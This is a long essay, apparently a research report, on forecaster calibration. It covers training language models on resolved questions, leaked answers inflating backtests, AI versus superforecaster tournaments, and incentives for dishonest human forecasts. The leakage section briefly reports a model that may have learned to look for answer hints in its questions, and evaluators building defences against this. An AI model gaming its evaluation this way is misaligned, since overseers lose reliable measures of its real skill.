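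*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tried the same reward on forecasts, using about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. About 40% of the time, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. The reward barely favored guessing, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.0025, compared with zero for "Unknown". The researchers added an extra point for a right answer, which raised that average to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Yes/no forecasts don't need this addition, because the model's only answer is a probability.

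### Calibration before and after training

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and about 100,000 questions generated by a program. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, far fewer questions and the logarithmic score as the reward. Afifi and colleagues let their model search for evidence during training, while the other two groups supplied their models with the news.

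| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | About 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | 500 generated from news | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 265 from Polymarket | 0.185 → 0.128 |

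Calibration improved in every test. The studies used different models and questions, so the table cannot show how many training questions are enough. The final figure in the first row comes from combining seven forecasts per question. Small tests exaggerate calibration error. Afifi and colleagues' test had about 26 questions in each of ten groups, and at that size even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.07 by chance.

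The models' discrimination also seems to have improved. In the 2026 study, the Brier score on Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179. If the gap between probability and frequency was about the same in every group of forecasts, better calibration explains roughly half of that fall and better discrimination the rest. By the same estimate, calibration explains only about a sixth of the 2025 model's improvement from 0.215 to 0.190. People in most of the experiments learned little from outcomes except how confident to be. But updating a model affects all the reasoning that led to a forecast, so the model can also learn from outcomes which evidence to rely on.

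But training can also reward bad reasoning that happens to end in a good forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main difficulties of training forecasters, because yes/no questions are easy to get right by accident. For example, in one of Afifi and colleagues' test runs, the trained model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. It searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign and reasoned as if that election were still to come. It forecast 20% and no meeting took place, so its Brier score was an excellent 0.04.

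Afifi and colleagues' trained model scored 0.254 overall (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other leading models. All five did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The test was hard because the researchers chose questions on which the market was undecided and hid its prices from the models. The market itself scored 0.189. Training made the model better calibrated than the other four, but did not make its forecasts very informative.

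### Correcting forecasts after the model has made them

Researchers can also leave the model alone and recalibrate its output. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that does this with Platt scaling. In its simplest form, the method raises the odds of every forecast to a power a:

new odds = (old odds)^a

With a = 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5) becomes 69%, 90% becomes almost 99%, and 50% stays the same. Values of a below 1 move forecasts towards 50%. Researchers choose the value that would have given the best scores on resolved questions. The full version can also shift all the forecasts up or down.

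Alur and colleagues needed to make their models' forecasts more extreme because they tended to be too close to 50%, for instance 60% when 85% was right. They attribute this to the way developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Models trained on right-or-wrong rewards give forecasts that are too extreme, so a correction that helps one model could harm another. The same is true of people, as Kelly and Mandel's underconfident analysts showed.

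Recalibration takes little compute. It can't improve discrimination, but it can improve calibration almost as much as training does. Damani and colleagues also built a separate model to estimate how likely the first model's answers were to be right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on the other sets, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the model trained with the Brier term. Researchers can't learn from either method how to correct forecasts of a kind that has never resolved.

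### How leaked answers inflate the results

Testing a model on past events, called backtesting, works only if the model doesn't already know what happened. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.20, but on one question in ten it finds the answer and forecasts it with near certainty. Its measured score will be about 0.18. That false improvement of 0.02 is almost as large as the whole improvement from training in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues.

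The answer to a resolved question may be in the model's original training text. A search engine may also reveal it, because websites update old articles and even the order of search results can reflect later events. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' program selected contained the answer in their wording. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for such hints.

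The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose researchers collect resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign by December. That question can have resolved by June only if the minister resigned. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

Lee and colleagues report that leaks of this kind, along with small samples, led to exaggerated claims in 2024 that language models were nearly as good as superforecasters. Later studies have been more careful. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages dated after the cutoff, and had another model check what was left. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends a stricter safeguard, which is to test models on questions that were still unresolved during training. Public tournaments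 go further and collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

### How the machines compare with people

By 2026, the best AI systems were doing about as well as skilled people in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, uses questions about published data, such as share prices, and questions from forecasting sites. In July, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. By then, a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI to beat the superforecasters' median score on the questions from forecasting sites. Overall, the differences between the superforecasters and systems by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were not statistically significant (p-values between 0.14 and 0.41), which is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

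In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. The superforecasters had answered in 2024, working mostly alone and rarely updating, and the Forecasting Research Institute warned that its own extrapolation from those answers becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also argued that many questions were of little use to decision-makers and that AI systems might be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

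Afifi and colleagues' results support the complaint about copying. When they showed the models the market price, the models' scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Seeing the price improved scores several times as much as training did. A system that copies a good market is still useful where one exists, but its score is little evidence of how well it would do on questions without a market.

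The complaint about old human forecasts does not apply to FutureEval, a Metaculus tournament, because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of the ten best.

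AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. The cup's questions resolved within four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best available. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. Even so, the best systems have now performed at or near the level of skilled people on short-term questions in three different comparisons.

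These results don't show that training on resolved questions was responsible. Many of the best systems combine several general-purpose models and add better searches. One person won the Cup after spending less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on his system.

### Does more feedback cure errors about AI?

One well-known forecast suggests that training on resolved questions has not improved calibration on AI. The top AI forecasters were as doubtful as the top human ones that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. That is only one miss, but like most of the human errors, it underestimated AI progress. The calibration figures above pool questions on every subject, so they could hide a persistent error about AI. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, 40% of the questions were about politics and 34% about finance, and the remaining quarter covered AI, weather and all other subjects.

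Adding more AI questions would help less than adding the same number of independent questions. Turtel and colleagues trained their 2026 model on forecasts made between July 2024 and January 2025. The answers to AI questions from those seven months depend on the same few advances, so the effective sample size stays small however many questions a program generates. A model trained on them could learn that AI progresses at the pace of that period. Its weights don't change after training, so it would have to infer any change of pace from the news.

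Models are also limited in how far ahead they can practise forecasting. A training question has to resolve after the model's original text ends, so that the model hasn't already read the answer, and before training on the questions begins. That gap is usually a year or two at most. Practising on ten-year forecasts would require a model that has read nothing from the past ten years, so it would know very little about modern AI. Afifi and colleagues used questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used days to several weeks. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

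Chandak and colleagues examined forecasts reaching to 2028, but only for consistency. After training, their model's forecasts were more consistent, improving by 44% on one type of measure and 19% on another. But a model's forecasts, like a person's, can be consistent and still wrong, since one consistent set can put AGI in 2030 and another in 2060.

Models also learn little about small probabilities from this training, because Afifi and colleagues, like IARPA, excluded events with market probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

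Developers can repeatedly give the same model a snapshot of the past, change its instructions or evidence, and see whether its forecast improves, which they cannot do with people. With enough questions about AI from different periods, they could test whether recent trends or older base rates gave better forecasts. But these tests would only cover time horizons over which questions have already resolved.

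To forecast further ahead, a model would need to estimate conditional probabilities so that it could judge how early signs bear on later events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts who spoke to the blog in late 2026 expected the systems to improve gradually on such questions but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

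## When prizes and reputation reward dishonest forecasts

Under a proper score, an honest forecast is the best choice only for someone who wants to maximize her expected score. Developers can make a language model's reward equal to its score, but a human forecaster may also want a prize, publicity or clients. Someone who wants to come first may do better by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Her calibration record then reflects her strategy as well as her judgment, so feedback on it can mislead her and anyone who relies on her forecasts.

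### One prize for the best score

Suppose eleven people all believe that an event has a 70% chance. A single prize goes to the best Brier score, and the organisers break ties by lot. If all eleven report 70%, each has a one in eleven chance of the prize, or 9%. If one of them reports 99% instead, she beats the others whenever the event happens, so she wins 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.29, but the prize depends only on who comes first.

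Exaggerating can also improve a forecaster's chance of winning when a rival disagrees with her. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely and a rival who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reported anything above 90%, she would expect an 80% chance of winning.

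Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. People whose private beliefs are well calibrated can therefore look overconfident. Calibration training wouldn't help them, because they already know that the 99% they report is too high. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that someone who uses the forecasts can adjust for the exaggeration, but that requires knowing how much the forecasters wanted to win.

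Some contestants do plan this way. Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, runs one each year on an American college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said in an interview that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Longer contests

Forecasters have less to gain from gambling on dishonest forecasts when a contest has more questions, because luck matters less. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest of five questions in which one player knew the true probability distributions. Honest forecasts put her in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of her answers raised this to 17.3%. With about ten questions, she had much less to gain from distorting one answer.

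But in another of their simulations, even ten yes/no questions were too few to favor honest forecasters. The players who most often reached the top five were skilled forecasters who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question they found most uncertain. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five least often, behind even a group of unskilled ones. Contests about AI may have fewer independent questions than they appear to, because the answers are correlated.

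*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, by Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), proves that a forecaster who is far better than her rivals can gain by making forecasts more cautious than her true beliefs, however many questions there are. Caution helps her because it makes an upset less likely.

Suppose a contest has 32 independent questions. The best forecaster knows which answer to each has a 70% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If she reports 70%, she beats them when at least 20 of the likelier answers turn out to be right, so her chance of winning is 87%. If she reports 60%, she needs only 18, and her chance rises to 97%. Her record would then make her look underconfident, even though she knew the correct probabilities.

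Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay roughly honest when each thinks she could win and is unsure enough about her opponent's ability and about the outcomes. The researchers expect this to be more common in contests of moderate length, such as geopolitical tournaments, because in a very long contest the weaker forecaster has no hope of winning.

Contest results are also an imperfect way to choose experts. Aldous argues in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. When many entrants are close to those probabilities, the winner may be the one whose small errors happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had a reason to care about rank, since the best of them became superforecasters.

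### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery instead. On a single question with n forecasters, each person's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + her score − the others' average score)

Here a score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so her chance of winning is highest when she maximizes her own expected score. In the example with eleven forecasters, reporting honestly still gives her a 9.1% chance of the prize, but reporting 99% now lowers it to 8.3%.

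However, the best forecaster usually loses this lottery. With n contestants, her chance of winning can never exceed 2/n, which is 18% with eleven contestants and 2% with a hundred. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's beliefs about the others, and AI questions rarely meet that condition.

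The second version also needs many questions. *WOMAC*, by Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), compares it with ordinary scoring of honest forecasters, using results from *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, by Frongillo and colleagues (2021). The number of questions needed to find the best of n forecasters grows in proportion to log n with ordinary scoring and to n log n with the lotteries. Going from 10 contestants to 100 therefore doubles the number of questions needed with ordinary scoring and multiplies it by 20 with the lotteries. Frongillo and colleagues designed a compromise that needs fewer questions than the lotteries, but it achieves only approximate honesty and still chooses the winner partly at random. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either method.

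Their own proposal scores each person, without a lottery, against a combination of the other contestants' forecasts, chosen to fit the outcomes of the other questions. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% might be compared with a combined forecast of 4% instead of with the outcome. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scores did. But like reciprocal scoring, the method could penalise someone who alone sees that a trend in AI has changed, and its incentives are hard to analyse.

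Organisers could avoid the problem by paying everyone according to their score. They prefer contests partly because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer.

### Reputation and the consensus

Most people who publish AI timelines are not competing for a prize, but many want to look well informed. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models how both motives affect forecasts of a quantity. In the model, everyone knows the consensus, each forecaster also has private evidence, and an honest forecast is a weighted average of the two.

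Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040, and a forecaster's private evidence, taken alone, points to 2030. If both deserve equal weight, her honest forecast is 2035. An audience that assumes she is honest can work backwards from 2035 and conclude that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she herself expects AGI around 2035, so she would look better informed if her evidence had pointed there. She can create that impression by reporting a date halfway between 2035 and 2040. If w is the weight that her evidence deserves, her best report is

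w² × (date from her evidence) + (1 − w²) × (consensus date)

With w at one half, this gives the middle of 2037. If the audience expects such shading, it no longer fools them, but the forecaster then can't convey her evidence in full. She may be able to communicate only something as coarse as "earlier than the consensus" or "later than the consensus".

In a large contest for the most accurate forecast, forecasters instead gain by moving away from the consensus, because many people will share the prize if AGI arrives close to the consensus date. When everyone reasons like this, a forecaster gives her evidence a weight of about 0.62 instead of 0.5 and reports late 2033. People who know they are talented may also exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus to impress an audience, because better evidence justifies larger departures from it.

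The same private belief can therefore lead to a forecast of 2033, 2035 or 2037. A reader could work out the belief if she knew the forecaster's motive and how good the evidence was, but she usually knows neither.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports part of the reputation model. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This is mildly encouraging for AI timelines, since a weak consensus gives forecasters less of a shared view to repeat in place of their own.

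### Evidence from economic forecasters

Economists have published named forecasts for decades, so researchers can test whether reputation affects them. Lamont (2002) found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. The study used forecasts by 118 economists in *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). With every ten years of experience, their forecasts of economic growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, at a time when growth was often 2 or 3%.

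People who stayed with one employer changed little. Most of the change came from 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names and, in Lamont's view, had more need of publicity. Their new incentives may explain the change, but the group is small, and economists may start their own firms when they become more confident in unusual views. *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2007) tested the same idea on 26 years of growth forecasts. The results fitted the hypothesis that forecasters in industries that value publicity most make the most extreme and least accurate predictions.

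If publicity causes exaggeration, anonymous forecasts should be more moderate. The best-known anonymous survey is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark tested Lamont's result on this survey and found the opposite. But in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2013), Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were more spread out than those in a comparable survey that names its forecasters.

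Anonymity may make little difference because participants often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for the public. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, therefore looked for strategic forecasting in the anonymous survey itself. They found that forecasters gave too little weight to information everybody had, such as the previous survey's average, and too much to their own information. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it keeps secret for five years, showed no such pattern.

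Gemmi and Valchev conclude that the forecasters want to stand out. They estimate that true disagreement is 20 to 80% smaller than the survey suggests. But forecasters who are honestly overconfident in their own models could produce a similar pattern, and the Federal Reserve's staff may differ from private forecasters in more than their incentives. An Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts offers a more controlled test, because its organisers chose what participants learned about the consensus. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* reports that the firms still tended to move their forecasts away from it.

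Exaggeration can improve a group's average. When people overweight their private evidence, their individual errors tend to cancel out in the average, which keeps more of what each person knows. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that strategic exaggeration made the survey's average 30 to 100% more precise. An official might therefore learn more from the average of many AI timelines than from any single one, as long as the forecasters don't all exaggerate in the same direction.

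### Scores that teach exaggeration

A forecasting site can also reward dishonest forecasts by accident. Sempere and Lawsen describe a flaw in the score used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, which averages a forecaster's daily errors over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, a forecaster's first two weeks of forecasts determine her whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. She can therefore expect a better score if she forecasts more than 10% during those two weeks.

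If q is the true probability and errors after a "no" count for only a fraction d of errors after a "yes", her best report for those two weeks is

q / (q + d(1 − q))

Averaging a forecaster's score over the days a question was open can reward exaggeration if the question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a one-year question, and no chance after that. Reporting 74% for those two weeks gives the best expected score. Many AI questions can close early like this, such as whether a company will announce some ability by a given date. Weighting each day by the question's planned length instead of its actual length, as Metaculus does, fixes the problem.

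Forecasters can respond to such a flaw without noticing it. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, early forecasts on Good Judgment Open were too high, an error the score would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone planned this. People may treat the score as feedback and gradually learn habits that improve it but make them less calibrated, or people who already have such habits may rise to the top of the rankings.

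The IARPA tournament had this flaw too. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem at the time, but that other participants voted against fixing it. The flaw can make pushing a group's combined forecasts towards 0% or 100% look useful, as the Good Judgment Project did. Sempere and Lawsen guess that this effect was small.

Even a proper score can lead people to avoid the most uncertain questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Contests also discourage people from sharing evidence. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and after the first round drew few comments, it required each participant to publish at least three. One of the site's top ten forecasters admitted commenting less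 over time because it was "better for me not to share".

### Rewards that arrive too late

A score many years away may not influence a forecaster. A leading forecaster on the site CSET-Foretell was asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He wrote that a "yes" would soon earn him a lot of points, but a "no" would probably come only in five years, when he "wouldn't care".

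The formula for the flawed score also applies to this kind of impatience. If he gave the event a 10% chance and cared a tenth as much about a late score as an early one, he would do best by reporting 53%. Questions about whether AGI will arrive by 2050 also tempt forecasters to report too high a probability, because they would be scored soon if AGI arrived early but only decades later if it didn't arrive.

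Forecasters are tempted to report probabilities that are too low for catastrophes. A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 30% chance, but would care only a fifth as much about her score if it happened, does best by reporting about 8%. For human extinction, she does best by reporting 0%, since nobody would be left to penalise her. The scoring rule would not deter her from this, though concern for her public reputation for honesty might.

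### Forecasts that change what they predict

The proof that the Brier score is proper also assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event. A public warning about AI may lead a company to fix the problem it describes, and a published timeline may bring AGI closer by persuading investors to spend more.

Suppose an incident has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast of r prompts precautions that reduce the chance to 40% × (1 − r). If a forecaster publishes 40%, the chance falls to 24%, which makes her forecast too high. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is about 29%.

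Yet a forecast of 33% has a slightly better expected Brier score than 29%. The stronger warning lowers the actual chance to 27%, so the forecast is too high, but the outcome is also easier to predict. The score therefore rewards her for influencing the outcome as well as for predicting it.

A timeline that speeds up investment works in the opposite direction. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 without a published forecast, and publishing a forecast of r raises that chance by a fifth of r, then the forecast that matches the resulting chance is 37.5%. This effect is hard to measure because investors also see the advances that lead forecasters to choose earlier dates.

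In an extension of their model, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a similar case in financial markets, where analysts predict a share price that their own forecasts affect. An honest analyst then has to predict how the market will react to her forecast and her rivals' forecasts, as well as what the company is worth.

Warnings also distort feedback when they prompt companies to take precautions. If a forecaster gives incidents a 40% chance and only 24% of them happen, she will look overconfident, though 40% may have been right had she not warned anyone. If she then lowers her forecasts, companies will take fewer precautions and more incidents will happen. She could avoid this by giving one forecast that assumes nobody acts and another that accounts for the likely response, but usually only the second can be scored. Keeping forecasts secret until the question resolves would remove the distortion,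 but companies couldn't use them to prevent incidents.

### AI forecasters with something to gain

Leaders of AI companies have a financial reason to predict rapid progress, since such predictions may attract investors and recruits. The closest well-studied parallel is the stock analyst, whose employer may want business from the companies the analyst covers. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that, among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones had more successful careers. In their model, a reward for optimism distorts forecasts more when the forecaster's own information is good and public information is poor. A company leader who has seen AI models that the public has not is in that position.

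Other AI forecasters also have incentives.

| Forecaster | Possible reason to exaggerate | Possible reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Early AGI dates attract money and staff | Talk of danger may bring regulation |
| Advocate for AI safety | Alarming forecasts attract attention and may prompt precautions | False alarms cost credibility |
| Sceptic | A lone doubter gets the credit if progress stalls | Visible advances make strong doubts embarrassing |
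| Evaluator of AI models | Worrying results make evaluations seem more important | Companies control access to their models |

An advocate can misstate a forecast for unselfish reasons. Sempere and Lawsen point out that the Ebola forecast that prevents the most deaths may not be the most accurate one. Someone who believes the same about AI forecasts could overstate a risk with a clear conscience, but her forecasts would be less useful to an official weighing that risk against others.

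These incentives don't prove that anyone is lying. Forecasts would differ even if everyone were honest, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies and people who fear it are more likely to campaign about it. Journalists may also quote bold forecasters more often than cautious ones. Todd found that company leaders were slightly over-optimistic, as one would expect from their incentives. But superforecasters, who had less at stake, made larger errors in the other direction, so ignoring the interested parties would have made forecasts of AI progress worse.

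To show that a forecaster is dishonest, researchers need evidence that her reports differ from her beliefs. Landgraf described his strategy himself, and some forecasters in Karger and colleagues' COVID-19 study admitted that their reports and beliefs differed. Researchers could look for such differences in AI forecasting by asking people for a confidential forecast on the day they publish one. A gap between the two forecasts would be much better evidence of dishonesty than a financial interest, though people who worry about leaks might repeat the public figure.

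Without such evidence, a reader can still allow for incentives by asking how likely the person would be to make the same forecast if it were wrong. Suppose a company leader would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were coming that soon and 60% of the time if it were not. Hearing that prediction should multiply the reader's odds of early AGI by only 1.5. If the leader instead said that AGI was more than five years away, that should divide the odds by four. The calculation is the same whether the leader's optimism is strategic or sincere.

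## What keeping a public prediction log does

A prediction log is a dated list of forecasts that a person or organisation later grades and sometimes publishes. Writing a forecast down records what the forecaster thought at the time, and scoring it gives her feedback. Publishing the log lets readers who suspect her of exaggerating check her earlier forecasts, and publishing the scores puts her reputation at stake. Most logs combine these steps, although each may affect her forecasts differently.

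### Misremembered forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied how people remember their own forecasts. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people estimated the probabilities of events that might occur during President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, then tried to recall their estimates after the trips. *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) reports that people who had thought Nixon unlikely to meet Mao later remembered thinking it likely. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

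Hindsight bias can distort feedback even for a calibrated forecaster. Suppose she gives ten events a 60% chance and six of them happen, so her Brier score is 0.24. Later she remembers saying 75% for the six that happened and 45% for the four that didn't, which would give a score of 0.12. Because every event she remembers putting at 75% happened and none of those at 45% did, she will conclude that she was too cautious and start making her forecasts too extreme.

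Hindsight bias also affects people's guesses about what they would have predicted without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975, but replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Those experiments did not ask people to recall forecasts they had actually made, and misremembering those forecasts is the problem a log solves. Warning people about the bias has little effect, so a dated record is the safer remedy.

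The record has to be precise, however. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed also tend to argue that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A probability and a deadline rule out both defences, as long as the forecaster can't quietly edit them afterwards.

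### Answering to an audience

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's views to others. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects people's decisions but doesn't always improve them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Accountability helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know.

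*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) suggests why these conditions matter. People tend to adopt their audience's view when they know it, because that takes little effort. When they don't know it, they think more flexibly and criticise their own ideas in advance. But once they have committed themselves to a position, they put their effort into defending it.

Publishing AI timelines without scoring them could make a forecaster more conventional, because she often knows what her readers believe, or more stubborn, because she has an earlier forecast to defend. Scores should weaken both tendencies, because pleasing her readers or defending an old forecast won't improve her score if the forecast is wrong.

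In Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, participants saw people's answers to 16 items on a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. Some participants knew that their predictions would be anonymous, while others learned beforehand that they would have to justify them. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list this experiment among those in which accountability improved calibration, but also cite others in which it made people more defensive or more attached to failing investments.

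Accountability can also change which errors people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are developing nuclear weapons, but who require different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm. If the public blames them for missing a threat, they may all start raising the alarm on less evidence. They will then miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms, without getting any better at telling which countries are developing weapons. A forecaster mocked for missing an AI breakthrough could likewise start predicting breakthroughs on less evidence.

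### Answering for results or for methods

In 2014 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project tested whether to judge its forecasters on their results, their methods or both. It randomly assigned 1,850 people to these three conditions and asked them up to 137 questions over ten months. Everyone had the same 90-minute training.

Forecasters judged on results received a Brier score each time one of their questions resolved and could see their rank. Those judged on methods received a monthly score out of 100. Half the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. This group learned how their questions had resolved, but saw their Brier scores only after the season.

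The table scores the average forecast of each group on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 |
| Results and methods | 0.30 |
| Methods | 0.33 |
| Nothing (not a randomly assigned group) | 0.41 |

The group judged on results beat the group judged on methods, and its lead was larger on later questions. The average difference between individuals was smaller, at 0.018, and only just significant. The growing lead is weak evidence that people learn from scores, which the project's comparisons of veterans with newcomers had not shown. But the lead could also have grown because the people judged on methods, who earned points for posting links and writing useful comments, had less time to work on their probabilities.

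The last row is an imperfect substitute for the group without scores that the project's training experiment lacked. The people in it were also recruited differently, used a separate site, and received neither training nor feedback on outcomes. Lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor score, because another untrained group that did receive scores reached 0.27, but the other differences might explain it.

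Forecasters judged on their methods wrote more persuasive explanations than those judged on their results. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the first group, compared with 8.2% for the second. When readers did change their forecasts, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A persuasive explanation for an AI timeline may likewise reflect what the forecaster has practised more than how accurate she is.

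### Accountable but rarely scored

Intelligence analysts have to defend their judgments to managers and officials, but they seldom see a record of their accuracy. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes built such a record from about six years of Canadian reports, the same forecasts that Friedman cites as underconfident. In the internal versions, 15 analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

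The analysts' forecasts were accurate. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074 on the scale from 0 to 1. The analysts also rarely hedged with forecasts between 40% and 60%. But they were underconfident by about 8 percentage points. When Mandel and Barnes raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2, the typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction, because they chose the power using the same forecasts.

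The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. The first pattern is the reverse of the usual hard–easy effect. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to answer to several sceptical audiences made the analysts cautious. This is plausible, but nobody varied the pressure to test it. In Kelly and Mandel's experiment, where this pressure was largely absent, analysts were underconfident on the yes/no questions even before their training, although Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence.

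*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, again found good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that the forecasts were good mainly because the topics were easy.

### More moderate opinions

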